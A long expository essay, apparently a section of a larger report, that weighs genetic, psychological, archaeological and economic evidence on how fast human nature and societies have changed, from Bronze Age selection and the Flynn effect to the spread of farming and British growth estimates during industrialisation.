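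Selection on the genetic score for performance on intelligence tests was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at roughly twice its long-run rate, and the team found almost none afterwards. The Roman farmer's daughter raised in a modern city might have a slightly different risk of catching tuberculosis, but this evidence suggests that selection since her time would not have put her at a disadvantage in school.

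### Genetic change within a lifetime

None of the changes comes close to passing the lifetime test. The main variant behind coeliac disease, an intolerance of gluten, rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in 4,000 years, or about a third of a percentage point per lifetime. This is one of the fastest rises on record. One variant that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis spread even faster in northern Europe more than 3,500 years ago. At its estimated rate, it would have gone from 10 percent to about 11 percent in seventy years.

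The fastest shift in a behavioural score comes from modern Iceland, where researchers had good records. Reich cites a 2017 study that found the schooling score fell by about 0.1 standard deviations within a century, many times faster than the ancient trend and in the opposite direction. At that rate, the average person would move from the 50th percentile to about the 47th over a lifetime. Icelanders nevertheless spent far more years in school at the end of the century than at the beginning.

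A violent change of environment doesn't necessarily produce detectable selection either. Reich and colleagues examined the DNA of about 30,000 African Americans, whose ancestors had gone through enslavement and a new continent's diseases. They looked for places in the genome where African or European ancestry was unusually common, which would suggest that selection had favoured it, and found none. Reich attributes this to the short time selection had to act, perhaps five generations. Even a 2 percent advantage per generation would have added up to only about 10 percent, too little for them to detect.

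The dates of skeletons are uncertain by 10 to 20 generations, so in ancient DNA a burst of selection during a single epidemic would look like a gradual trend. But a large burst with lasting effects would still add to the total change. When it was rising fastest, in the Bronze Age, the genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by about 0.4 standard deviations in 2,000 years, which makes a sudden transformation within that period unlikely.

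Migration can change a region's gene pool much faster than selection can, as happened when the steppe herders arrived. But migration mostly rearranges existing human variation, and replacing one group with another does not give the species new dispositions.

### Technology came first

Selection sped up after people changed how they lived, often long after. Farming spread from the Middle East into Europe starting about 8,500 years ago, but selection on immune and metabolic genes intensified only around 5,000 years ago. Reich told Dwarkesh that this surprised him, because one might expect the largest response to the first crops. He suggests that the Bronze Age was a greater shock to the body because people lived closer to each other and to their animals, and caught more diseases from both.

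Adult milk digestion is the clearest case. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy, and a genetic variant that preserves it is of little use to adults who have no milk. Hawks notes that selection for the ability occurred only where dairy animals were important to the diet. People first had to tame the animals and learn to milk them, and later generations kept up both practices for thousands of years while the variant spread.

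Genes also affected which ways of living spread. Hawks argues that people who could digest milk had more surviving children in some places, which helped dairying populations grow. But people had to keep herds before this could happen.

This order is a problem for the sceptic's second premise, that society changes fundamentally only when human nature does. Farming changed society thousands of years before the strongest genetic response to it. Only about ten generations have passed since industrialization began. In that time, a variant with a 1 percent advantage would have risen from a frequency of 50 percent to only about 52 percent, so selection can explain very little of the difference between life in 1750 and life today. If people's minds have changed much since then, the causes are more likely to be upbringing, schooling and institutions, which can change without any change in DNA.

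## Historical and psychological evidence on how minds have changed

Anthropologists have found some mental traits in every society they have studied, but psychologists and historians have found others that changed a great deal within a few generations.

### What people everywhere share

*Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) defines human universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind that occur among all known peoples, "so far as the record has been examined". Researchers have identified hundreds. Brown's list in *Human Universals* includes affection, attachment, envy, baby talk, mourning and beliefs about misfortune.

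A trait can be universal without being inborn. People fall ill and die in every society, so every society would probably form beliefs about disease and death even if those beliefs were not inborn. The list also covers only peoples described in writing, which leaves out most of our species' 300,000 years.

In 2018 the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and colleagues studied shame among 899 people in 15 small-scale societies. In each society, some participants rated how ashamed they would feel if they had done various discreditable things, while others rated how badly they would think of someone who did them. In every society, the acts that people said would shame them most were roughly those that others judged most harshly. We would expect this if people inherit a disposition to protect their reputation. It is hard to explain by a shared culture, since the societies had different languages, religions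 and ways of making a living.

Facial expressions seem to be less uniform. When Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed photographs to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, many saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear.

Psychologists have often assumed that human psychology varies less than it does, because they mostly tested Western students. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues made this criticism in 2010 and called such people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). One of their examples, described in Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*, is that caution about risking money might be a recent habit of industrial societies that researchers had mistaken for human nature.

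Brown's list also records only whether a trait exists. People everywhere can share a disposition but act on it far more in one century than in another.

### Intelligence tests

Scores on intelligence tests rose during most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated an average gain of 0.28 points a year. At that rate, scores rise about 20 points in seventy years, or 1.3 standard deviations (one standard deviation is 15 points on the usual scale). The genetic score for intelligence test results in ancient West Eurasia changed about 250 times more slowly.

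The rise has since stopped or reversed in several countries. In Norway, men born in 1991 scored five points lower than men born in 1975, according to the World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018), so the fall was about as fast as the earlier rise. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg looked for the cause using army test scores for men born between 1962 and 1991. Both the rise and the fall appeared between brothers, which rules out a genetic explanation, as Bratsberg and Rogeberg point out in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). If the population's genes had changed because some families had more children than others, brothers should still have scored about the same on average, whenever they were born.

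Norwegians probably did not become generally more intelligent and then less so. Their army has used the same test since 1954, with puzzles about figures, questions about similar words, and mathematical problems. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that a change in general ability could not explain the trends in all three parts. Scores rose until 1993, mainly on the figure puzzles, and then fell, mainly on words and mathematics. Researchers cited in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* suggest that young men now leave calculation to their devices and no longer know some of the test's old-fashioned words.

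The pattern extends beyond Norway. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, by psychologists at the University of Vienna and their colleagues, draws on more than 3,000 score changes from 1909 to 2025. The trends ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the skill. The team also warns that the same score may mean different things in different generations, which limits what anyone can conclude from a trend. A 2026 study of older Europeans, described in SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, found improvement from one generation to the next, but again in particular skills rather than in general intelligence.

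The Flynn effect therefore passes the lifetime test as a change in what people can do with their minds. It is much weaker evidence that human nature in the narrow sense has changed, because people can get better at figure puzzles without acquiring new motives or emotions.

### The fall in homicide

In 1278 royal judges in London reviewed 145 killings from the previous twenty-five years, or nearly six a year. If the city had about 40,000 inhabitants, this was about 15 killings per 100,000 people a year. The killings typically began with a quarrel, often after drinking, and two followed a game of chess.

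*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collected about 390 such estimates for premodern Europe from more than ninety publications and added national statistics for later periods.

| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
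| 20th century | 1.4 |

The medieval figures are uncertain. The highest estimate for fourteenth-century Oxford, 110, comes from four years of records in a town of about 6,000 people, and hardly any usable English records survive from the two centuries after 1350. For such reasons, some historians reject the idea that homicide rates have fallen steadily since the Middle Ages, although they accept that killings became rarer in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* is not an independent check, because its early figures come from a later compilation by Eisner.

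Many early killers were never tried, so estimates based on trials may be too low and the true fall in killings larger. Better medicine, however, makes killings fall more than violence does, since a modern surgeon could save many people who would once have died of a stab wound. But most of the fall came before the late nineteenth century, while doctors could still do little about such wounds.

In Scandinavia, Eisner's average dropped from 24 in the first half of the seventeenth century to 3 in the first half of the eighteenth. If the decline was steady, the rate fell by about three-quarters within a seventy-year lifetime. Eisner discusses possible causes, including stronger states, Protestantism and a growing habit of self-control, but notes that scholars devised most of these explanations after seeing the trend.

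The kind of person who killed changed much less. The age and sex of violent offenders stayed nearly the same for centuries, with young men committing most of the violence. This suggests that young men remained about as inclined to fight over an insult, but that their societies gave them more reasons not to. Hume's distinction between constant motives and changing manners fits these data well.

### Church rules and individualism

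In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019), Henrich and three colleagues propose that the medieval Church changed how Europeans think by changing whom they could marry. They observe that most farming societies organised life around clans and often favoured marriage between cousins. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, gradually extended its ban on marrying relatives as far as sixth cousins. It also opposed arranged marriages, polygamy and legal adoption. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent families.

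The team argues that people adapt to such arrangements as they grow up. Someone who depends on a clan benefits from loyalty and obedience, while someone who has to find partners outside the family benefits from a reputation for treating strangers fairly.

To test this, the researchers assembled 24 psychological measures. Some came from surveys and laboratory games, and others from behaviour, such as voluntary blood donations and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. In one task, participants decided whether a rabbit belonged with a dog, because both are animals, or with a carrot, because rabbits eat carrots. The researchers treated choosing the dog as a sign of analytical thinking.

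Countries that had spent longer under the Western Church were more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. Length of exposure had a correlation of 0.63 with a scale combining 17 of the psychological measures. After controls for geography, 500 more years of exposure was associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of the measures, including creativity and trust in outsiders. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which had looser rules on cousin marriage, showed no such relationship after the same controls.

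Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in many ways. The team therefore also compared regions within European countries, and adult children of immigrants living in the same country. Among these children, those whose parents came from places with longer exposure to the Western Church tended to be more individualistic. They all lived under the same laws, so the difference could come from upbringing but not from present-day institutions.

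These comparisons show where psychological differences lie today. They include no medieval people, so the researchers have to infer how the differences arose. Schulz and colleagues concede that they cannot firmly establish the causes without a decisive natural experiment. Perhaps communities already becoming individualistic accepted the Church's rules more readily. If the theory is right and the effect built up evenly, a difference of one standard deviation per 500 years amounts to about 0.14 standard deviations per lifetime. That is much faster than the genetic trends, but too slow for anyone to notice.

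### Did the English become more industrious before industry?

The economic historian Gregory Clark gave inheritance a larger role in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He studied English wills from around 1600 and found that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were not enough good positions for all the rich men's children, so many took humbler occupations. Clark argued that they brought with them the habits that had made their parents rich, such as patience, thrift and hard work. In his account, these habits spread through the population over several centuries by upbringing, genes or both, and prepared England for the Industrial Revolution. He cited falling interest rates, rising literacy and declining violence as signs of the change.

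The size of the effect depends on how strongly children resemble their parents. Suppose that parents, counted once for each surviving child, are 0.1 standard deviations more patient than the average adult, and that children acquire 30 percent of this advantage. Average patience then rises by 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Between 1250 and 1800, about twenty generations, it would rise by 0.6, which could matter to an economy. If children acquired only 10 percent, the total would be 0.2. (These numbers are invented, since nobody measured the patience of medieval parents.)

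Clark's signs of changing character also have other explanations. Interest rates fall when lenders feel safer, and printing gave people more reason to learn to read. Violence is also a poor guide, since Sweden's homicide rate had fallen to 1.3 per 100,000 by 1754, close to England's, but Sweden industrialised much later. Ancient DNA from West Eurasia offers little support for the genetic version of his argument, because it shows almost no selection during the past 2,000 years on the genetic score for intelligence test results. That does not rule out selection for patience, or the spread of thrift by example.

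Even if Clark is right, traits that took centuries to spread can't by themselves explain why growth accelerated when it did, though industry might have depended on them.

### Reading minds from portraits and books

Researchers can't survey people from past centuries, so some infer their attitudes from paintings and writing. In 2020 the psychologists Lou Safra and Nicolas Baumard, with two colleagues, used an algorithm to analyse nearly 2,000 English portraits from the sixteenth century onwards and several thousand from elsewhere in western Europe. The algorithm estimated how trustworthy each face would look to a modern viewer, partly from features such as a slight smile. Its ratings rose over time, especially as countries grew richer, and the researchers linked this to a rise in social trust.

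Many scholars objected strongly to using portraits to measure trust. A painted smile depends on fashion, the painter's skill and how the sitter wanted to appear, and few poor people sat for portraits. A face that looks trustworthy is also weak evidence that its owner was honest, and even weaker evidence that neighbours trusted one another. The method can detect a change in how wealthy people presented themselves, but connecting that change to what they felt requires other evidence.

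Books provide far more data but have a similar weakness. In 2021 Johan Bollen and colleagues searched the texts of more than 14 million books for short phrases typical of depressed thinking, and found a surge after about 1980. Benjamin Schmidt, Steven Piantadosi and Kyle Mahowald replied that the collection contained a larger share of fiction for recent years, and that because fictional characters talk about their feelings, this could produce the surge without any change in readers or writers.

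### How much faster culture changes than bodies

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The artefacts included arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and houses. For each one, Perreault used a measurement such as length or thickness at two dates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and calculated

rate = |ln(*x*₂ / *x*₁)| / time between the dates

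A simple average of these rates would be misleading, because change looks faster over short intervals. Suppose potters make their pots 10 percent thicker over twenty years and then return to the old thickness over the next twenty. An archaeologist with pots from all three dates sees two rapid changes, while one with only the first and last sees none. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely than old ones, so change in recent centuries looks faster than it was. Comparing a century of modern history with ten thousand years of prehistory creates the same problem.

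Perreault corrected for this by fitting a separate line to each group, relating the rate to the length of the interval. The lines give these typical changes in size:

| Interval | Artefacts | Animals' bodies |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Seventy years | 13% | 3.5% |
| A thousand years | 42% | 6% |

The seventy-year figures follow from Perreault's equations. The gap widens with time. It is also larger when Perreault measures time in generations, because many of the animals breed much faster than people do.

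The comparison probably understates the fastest cultural changes, because Perreault used only cases with good evidence of continuity. When one style of pot abruptly replaces another, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local potters changed their style or new people moved in. He also notes that the results may not apply to social norms or political institutions. And some practices barely change for centuries, as when Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years.

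### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

The closest thing to a claim that human nature changed abruptly comes from archaeology. The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that people began to behave in a fully modern way only about 50,000 years ago, probably because a genetic change had reorganised the brain and perhaps made modern language possible. According to a statement of this position quoted in reading notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, only remains from the past 40,000 years routinely show the ingenuity and complex beliefs of foragers known from history.

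Klein's hypothesis is hard to test on fossils. Skulls reached modern size long before 50,000 years ago, and a change in the brain's wiring would leave no mark on them. The argument therefore depends on when certain objects became common.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, replied that the revolution only seemed to have happened because researchers had focused too much on Europe, where modern people arrived late and brought their skills with them. In Africa, the ingredients of modern behaviour, including blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange, appeared at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans had assembled this behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents. Klein also placed its origin in Africa.

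The two sides disagree partly about how much evidence is enough. The standard in the MIT notes for accepting art older than 50,000 years is large numbers of clearly patterned objects from sealed, well-dated layers. This is a sensible guard against mistaking scratches for art, but early art may have been rare or made of wood and skin, in which case an honest search would still miss it. Finds since 2000 have favoured the gradual view. For example, excavators at Blombos Cave in South Africa found engraved ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old.

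Tools may be a poor measure of minds. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't* describes how John Shea, an archaeologist who makes stone tools himself, examined tools from a 195,000-year-old site in Ethiopia. Their makers had worked several kinds of rock with skill, and Shea saw little difference between them and toolmakers today. He thinks archaeologists should stop dividing people into primitive and modern.

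Genetic evidence is also a problem for Klein. The ancestors of the San people of southern Africa began to separate from those of most other living people well over 100,000 years ago, yet the descendants of both groups have language, art and the rest of Brown's universals. If a mutation 50,000 years ago had made these possible, it would have had to spread across populations that were already partly separate. Interbreeding could have spread it, but a simpler explanation is that both groups inherited the capacity from before they separated.

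Either answer is a problem for the argument from human nature. If Klein is right, human nature once changed abruptly, which contradicts the first premise, although one such change in 300,000 years gives little reason to expect another soon. If McBrearty and Brooks are right, the first premise stands, but people with essentially modern minds foraged for tens of thousands of years before any of their descendants took up farming, which is further evidence against the second premise.

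## Archaeological evidence on how fast farming took over

The change from foraging to farming took thousands of years in the places where farming began. But once people had crops and herds to take with them, they could settle a new region within a few generations.

How fast farming took over also depends on what counts as farming. In *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) use "cultivation" for the work people do on soil and plants, "domestication" for the resulting changes in the plants, and "agriculture" for an economy based mainly on cultivation. These usually came in that order, often centuries or millennia apart.

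### What seeds and bones show

When an ear of wild wheat or barley ripens, it shatters and scatters its seed. In a few mutant plants, the ear stays whole until someone threshes it. Such plants reproduce badly in the wild, but harvesters collect more of their grain. If people sow part of the harvest, they plant more of the mutants each year. The scar where the ear breaks apart is smooth in wild plants and rough in domesticated ones. Archaeologists count both kinds of scar on charred remains of different ages to see how fast domestication went. Bones give similar evidence for animals, which usually became smaller under domestication.

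In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (2026), Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues applied several such methods at two neighbouring sites in southern Jordan. Before about 8700 BC, the barley and wheat at both sites were wild. By 7500 to 7000 BC, only one site was still inhabited, and most of the scars there were of the domesticated type.

The team also tested whether large grains were evidence that people were already tilling the soil, as many archaeologists had thought. Chemical traces of water supply showed that the larger barley grains tended to grow in wetter conditions, and the weeds mixed in with the early cereals were typical of untilled ground. The earliest growers seem to have managed wild stands of cereals, perhaps by keeping grazing animals away and occasionally resowing.

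Seeds can also mislead because they move through the soil. Archaeologists found twelve grains of rye at a roughly 6,000-year-old site in Romania, and researchers often cited them as the earliest rye of the European Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, report that two of the grains turned out to be medieval when dated directly.

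### Thousands of years to make a crop

Fuller and colleagues' 2025 study gives dates for the main period of change in several crops:

| Crop | What changed | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einkorn wheat | Ears stopped shattering | 9725–6660 BC | 3,100 years |
| Barley | Ears stopped shattering | 9080–6200 BC | 2,900 years |
| Rice | Ears stopped shattering | 5700–3500 BC | 2,200 years |
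| Chinese melon (shorter estimate) | Seeds became wider | 2500–2000 BC | 500 years |
| Kodo millet, an Indian cereal | Grains became wider | 500–115 BC | 400 years |

The share of barley ears that did not shatter rose by 96 percentage points over the whole period. That is a little over 2 points in a seventy-year lifetime, which is too slow for anyone to have noticed.

Kodo millet was domesticated much faster, by people who already grew other crops. It began as a weed in their fields, and Fuller and colleagues think they may have deliberately selected the better plants.

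Some researchers dispute the slow timetable for the first cereals, arguing that strong selection could have domesticated a plant in 100 to 200 years, according to Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*. *When half is more than the whole*, a study of wheat, warns against reading the changing proportions of scars too simply. A village's rubbish might, for example, combine a fully domesticated harvest with wild cereals from the hills. In that case the plants could have changed quickly, and the scars would show how slowly villagers gave up wild food, so the change in diet was slow on either reading.

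Even after a crop was fully domesticated, an agricultural economy could take thousands of years to develop. People in the Balsas region of Mexico were processing domesticated maize about 8,700 years ago, but cobs large enough to support settled farming life appeared only about 3,700 years ago. Fuller and colleagues note that people in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago but relied more on wild nuts for another 2,000 years.

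### Independent beginnings

Larson and colleagues count at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, and Fuller's 2014 study suggests there may have been more than 20. Most of these domestications began either 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Wheat and barley came from south-west Asia, rice and millets from China, maize and squash from Mexico, and bananas and taro from New Guinea.

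A change in human nature does not easily explain this pattern. The ancestors of the first farmers in New Guinea, Mexico and the Middle East had lived apart for tens of thousands of years, so a new mutation in one group could not have reached the others in time. A change in circumstances is more plausible. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) compares several explanations statistically and finds the best support for the idea that stronger differences between seasons encouraged early farming. Population density also affected where people invented farming. After that, its spread depended largely on distance from existing farmers.

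### A kilometre a year across Europe

In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza compared the radiocarbon dates of 53 early farming sites in Europe with their distances from the Middle East. Farming appeared to have spread steadily at about one kilometre a year. In *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005), Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman repeated the analysis with 735 sites and estimated a rate of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year.

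Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady pace with a "wave of advance". Farming families at the frontier have many children, and some of the children settle a short distance away, so the frontier moves even though nobody travels far. In the later version of the model,

speed = √(*am*/*T*) / (1 + *aT*/2)

Here *a* is the yearly growth rate at the frontier, *T* is the length of a generation, and *m* is the average squared distance that people move in a generation. The denominator accounts for children staying with their parents until they grow up, which slows the wave. Studies of recent populations suggest growth of about 3.2 percent a year, generations of 32 years and an average squared distance of about 1,550 square kilometres, or a move of roughly 40 kilometres. These values give a speed of 0.8 kilometres a year.

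The match with the archaeological estimate suggested that farmers had moved and that foragers had not simply copied them. Ancient DNA has since confirmed this for most of Europe. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* that migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean started the transition to farming in Europe, and that mixing with local foragers increased later.

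Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe. Pinhasi and colleagues stress how slow this was for the people involved. At one kilometre a year, the frontier moved only 70 kilometres in a lifetime. The average also includes long pauses, such as one of about a thousand years before farming crossed the English Channel. But the speed of the frontier does not measure how long the change took in any one valley, which might have gone from foraging to farming within a few years of the first farmers' arrival.

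### Britain around 4000 BC

Britain shows how fast the local change could be. Archaeologists used to disagree about whether British foragers had adopted farming themselves or farmers had brought it from the continent. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared DNA from 6 British foragers and 67 early British farmers and found overwhelming support for migration.

On average, about 74 percent of the British farmers' ancestry came from people from the Aegean. Much of the rest came from foragers on the continent, with whom the migrants' ancestors had already mixed. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* dates this mixing to about 5000 BC, a thousand years before farming reached Britain. The British farmers had only about 10 percent more forager ancestry than the closely related early farmers of Iberia, and some of this probably also came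 from the continent. The newcomers therefore replaced roughly nine-tenths or more of the ancestry in Britain's population.

Brace and colleagues estimate that farmers arrived between 3975 and 3722 BC. The farmers' ancestry appeared in central England, the last of five regions, 59 to 386 years later, or about 2 to 15 generations of 25 years. At about the same time, people switched from eating mainly seafood to eating food from the land, and the kinds of tools foragers used became rare. Forager ancestry never recovered, although it did in other parts of Europe.

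These dates come from a small number of skeletons, and the first appearance of farmers in a region does not mean they had occupied all of it. The DNA also doesn't show what happened to the foragers, who may have been few. If there were nine farmers for every forager, peaceful and complete mixing would have left the population with 10 percent forager ancestry. Disease or violence may have played a part, but neither is needed to explain the result.

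Other regions changed more slowly. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* contrasts the rapid change in western and central Europe with the Baltic, where people took up farming gradually, with little or no migration. In north-central Poland, farmers and foragers mixed repeatedly over three thousand years. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports foragers there without any farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC.

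### More births, then more deaths

Cemeteries show how farming affected population growth. Researchers divide the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 by the number who died at 5 or older. A high ratio usually means the population was growing, because a growing population has more children relative to adults. It can also reflect higher child mortality or chance in a small cemetery, so the method works best with many sites.

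The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found the same rise in many parts of the world. Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006) quotes him describing an "abrupt" increase in Europe of 20 to 30 percent in the proportion of immature skeletons over 500 to 700 years. An archaeologist can therefore call a change abrupt even if it lasts seven to ten lifetimes. His later analysis, *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* (2011), used 200 cemeteries. *When the world's population took off* puts the increase at about two births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* estimates that births per woman rose from 4.5 to 10 in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean.

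A separate method, counting radiocarbon dates, gives similar results. More people leave behind more hearths and rubbish, so the number of dates from each period is a rough guide to population. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* that these counts correlated with the evidence from European cemeteries, and that both showed faster population growth after farming arrived.

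Settled women probably had more children because they no longer had to carry infants long distances, ate more high-energy food and breastfed for a shorter time. *Bone spoons for prehistoric babies* describes human tooth marks on bone spoons that people at an early farming site in Serbia may have used to feed babies.

Early farming populations grew by about 1 to 2 percent a year. At these rates a village would have grown to two to four times its size in seventy years, and its older inhabitants would have noticed. But such growth could not last, since even 1 percent a year would multiply a population about 20,000 times in a thousand years. *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* uses a model in which a local farming population comes close to the maximum its land can support within 200 to 400 years.

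Deaths then caught up with births. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* lists the likely reasons, including new diseases, contamination by human waste, a diet with less protein and variety, and heavier work. Farming therefore supported many more people without making the average person healthier or better fed, and natural selection adapted them only slowly to the new conditions.

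### Was there an agricultural revolution?

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that there was no agricultural revolution. For thousands of years, communities combined small-scale growing with hunting, fishing and gathering, and some gave up farming again. They estimate that the transition to farming took about 3,000 years in northern China, 3,000 to 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico. They also deny that farming quickly produced kings and classes. One of their examples, cited in Reason's *Book Review*, is Çatalhöyük, an early farming settlement in what is now Turkey that seems to have had little hierarchy.

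The historian Walter Scheidel accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), he replies that "even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap". As farming allowed populations to grow, returning to foraging became harder because wild food could no longer feed everyone. By 2,500 years ago, farming had spread almost everywhere.

Scheidel makes a similar reply about hierarchy. If the transition to farming took thousands of years, it is not surprising that inequality took just as long to grow. The earliest large states all arose where people had domesticated plants early. The early centres of domestication that did not produce such states had crops that were hard to store or seize, such as the bananas and taro of New Guinea, or that yielded relatively little.

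Graeber and Wengrow are right that farming took over slowly in the places where it began. Their evidence supports the sceptic's view that societies do not change suddenly, but not the view that they stay much the same, since farming eventually changed them enormously.

### Applying the tests of suddenness

Farming passes the trend test when growth is measured over several thousand years. Discover gives a world population of perhaps 6 million just before farming began. Even if our species started with only 10,000 people 300,000 years ago, its population had grown by an average of just 0.002 percent a year up to that point. If there were about 250 million people in Roman times, growth over the next 9,000 years averaged about 0.04 percent a year, nearly twenty times as fast. Economists who fit models to the long record of growth often treat farming as a separate period for this reason. Long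 averages are a fairer comparison than the bursts of 1 or 2 percent in early villages, because foragers who entered an empty continent must also have multiplied quickly for a while.

Where people first domesticated plants, farming clearly fails the lifetime test. Someone born in the Middle East in 8000 BC would have lived to see slightly more domesticated barley, though perhaps also a much larger village. Some British foragers, however, may have been young when farmers settled their valley and grown old among people with a different language, diet and ancestry. For them the change may well have passed the test, although it depended on crops and skills that other people had spent thousands of years developing.

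The foresight test is the hardest to apply, because nobody at the time could write down what they expected. Fuller and colleagues think that the first cultivators could not have fully anticipated the long-term results of what they were doing. Someone who expected the next few decades to resemble the last few would usually have been right, and would have had no reason to imagine cities. Farming existed across the Channel for about a thousand years before it reached Britain. Over that time, forty generations of British foragers could have predicted that life would go on as before, and only the last would have been wrong. Foragers who heard about farming could have guessed what kind of change might come, but not when it would happen.

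## Economic records of how fast industrialisation was

The British government published no regular figures for national output during the Industrial Revolution, so historians have had to estimate the country's growth rates. In the 1960s many economic historians described a sharp take-off around 1800, but most now describe an acceleration that took a century or more.

### Estimating output before official statistics

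Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, estimated the economy's output product by product. For medieval farming they relied mainly on manors' accounts of their harvests and animals. For the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries they used probate inventories, which list what farmers owned when they died, and for later periods, farm accounts. Around 1300, English farmers grew wheat on about 2.43 million acres and got about 8 bushels per acre after setting aside seed, or about 19 million bushels in total. Five centuries later, the yield per acre had more than doubled.

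The team used rougher methods for industry and services. They estimated leather production from the number of hides and printing from the number of new book titles, and assumed housing grew in line with population. They then weighted each sector by its share of the economy. Tax and military records, such as the poll tax returns of 1381, show how many people worked in each sector.

As a check, the team calculated how much food their figures implied. They reckoned people needed about 1,500 kilocalories a day from the main crops and animals. The estimates give about 1,400 per person for the first decade of the 1300s and 2,000 for the 1380s, after the Black Death had killed nearly half the population. England could hardly have fed many more people in 1300, which counts against some historians' view that the population was much larger.

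Other historians add up incomes instead, since wages, rents and profits should together equal the value of what a country produces. But the two methods have given different results. Gregory Clark, whose theory of inherited thrift depends partly on such records, used incomes and found that people were no richer at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier. Using output, Broadberry and colleagues found that production per person doubled between 1270 and 1700.

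### How the take-off shrank

The early estimates of industrial growth were too high because of two mistakes. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial production had data for only 56 percent of industry. Hoffmann scaled up all the series to fill the gap, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the fastest-growing industries. If cotton makes up 6 percent of industry and grows by 7 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent, industry as a whole grows by about 1.4 percent. Doubling cotton's weight raises the estimate to 1.7 percent.

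According to Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, the other mistake was that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole used an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation when they estimated national income in 1962. Figures based on their work put growth at 2.7 percent a year from 1801 to 1830, enough to more than double output over those three decades.

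In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley separately revised these estimates and found much slower growth. The later series by Broadberry and colleagues is close to theirs:

| Period | Yearly growth of total output (Crafts and Harley) | Yearly growth of total output (Broadberry and colleagues) | Doubling time | Yearly growth of output per person (Broadberry and colleagues) | Doubling time |
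|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% | 0.63% | 110 years | 0.31% | 224 years |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 86 years | 0.19% | 365 years |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 45 years | 0.56% | 124 years |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 41 years | 0.25% | 278 years |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | 29 years | 1.22% | 57 years |

The doubling times follow from the series by Broadberry and colleagues. Output per person grew much more slowly than total output because the population was growing quickly.

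These revisions also imply that Britain was already richer in 1750 than Deane and Cole had thought. Historians know the size of the mid-nineteenth-century economy fairly well, so if it grew more slowly up to then, it must have started out larger. Some of the growth that Deane and Cole placed in the Industrial Revolution had therefore happened earlier.

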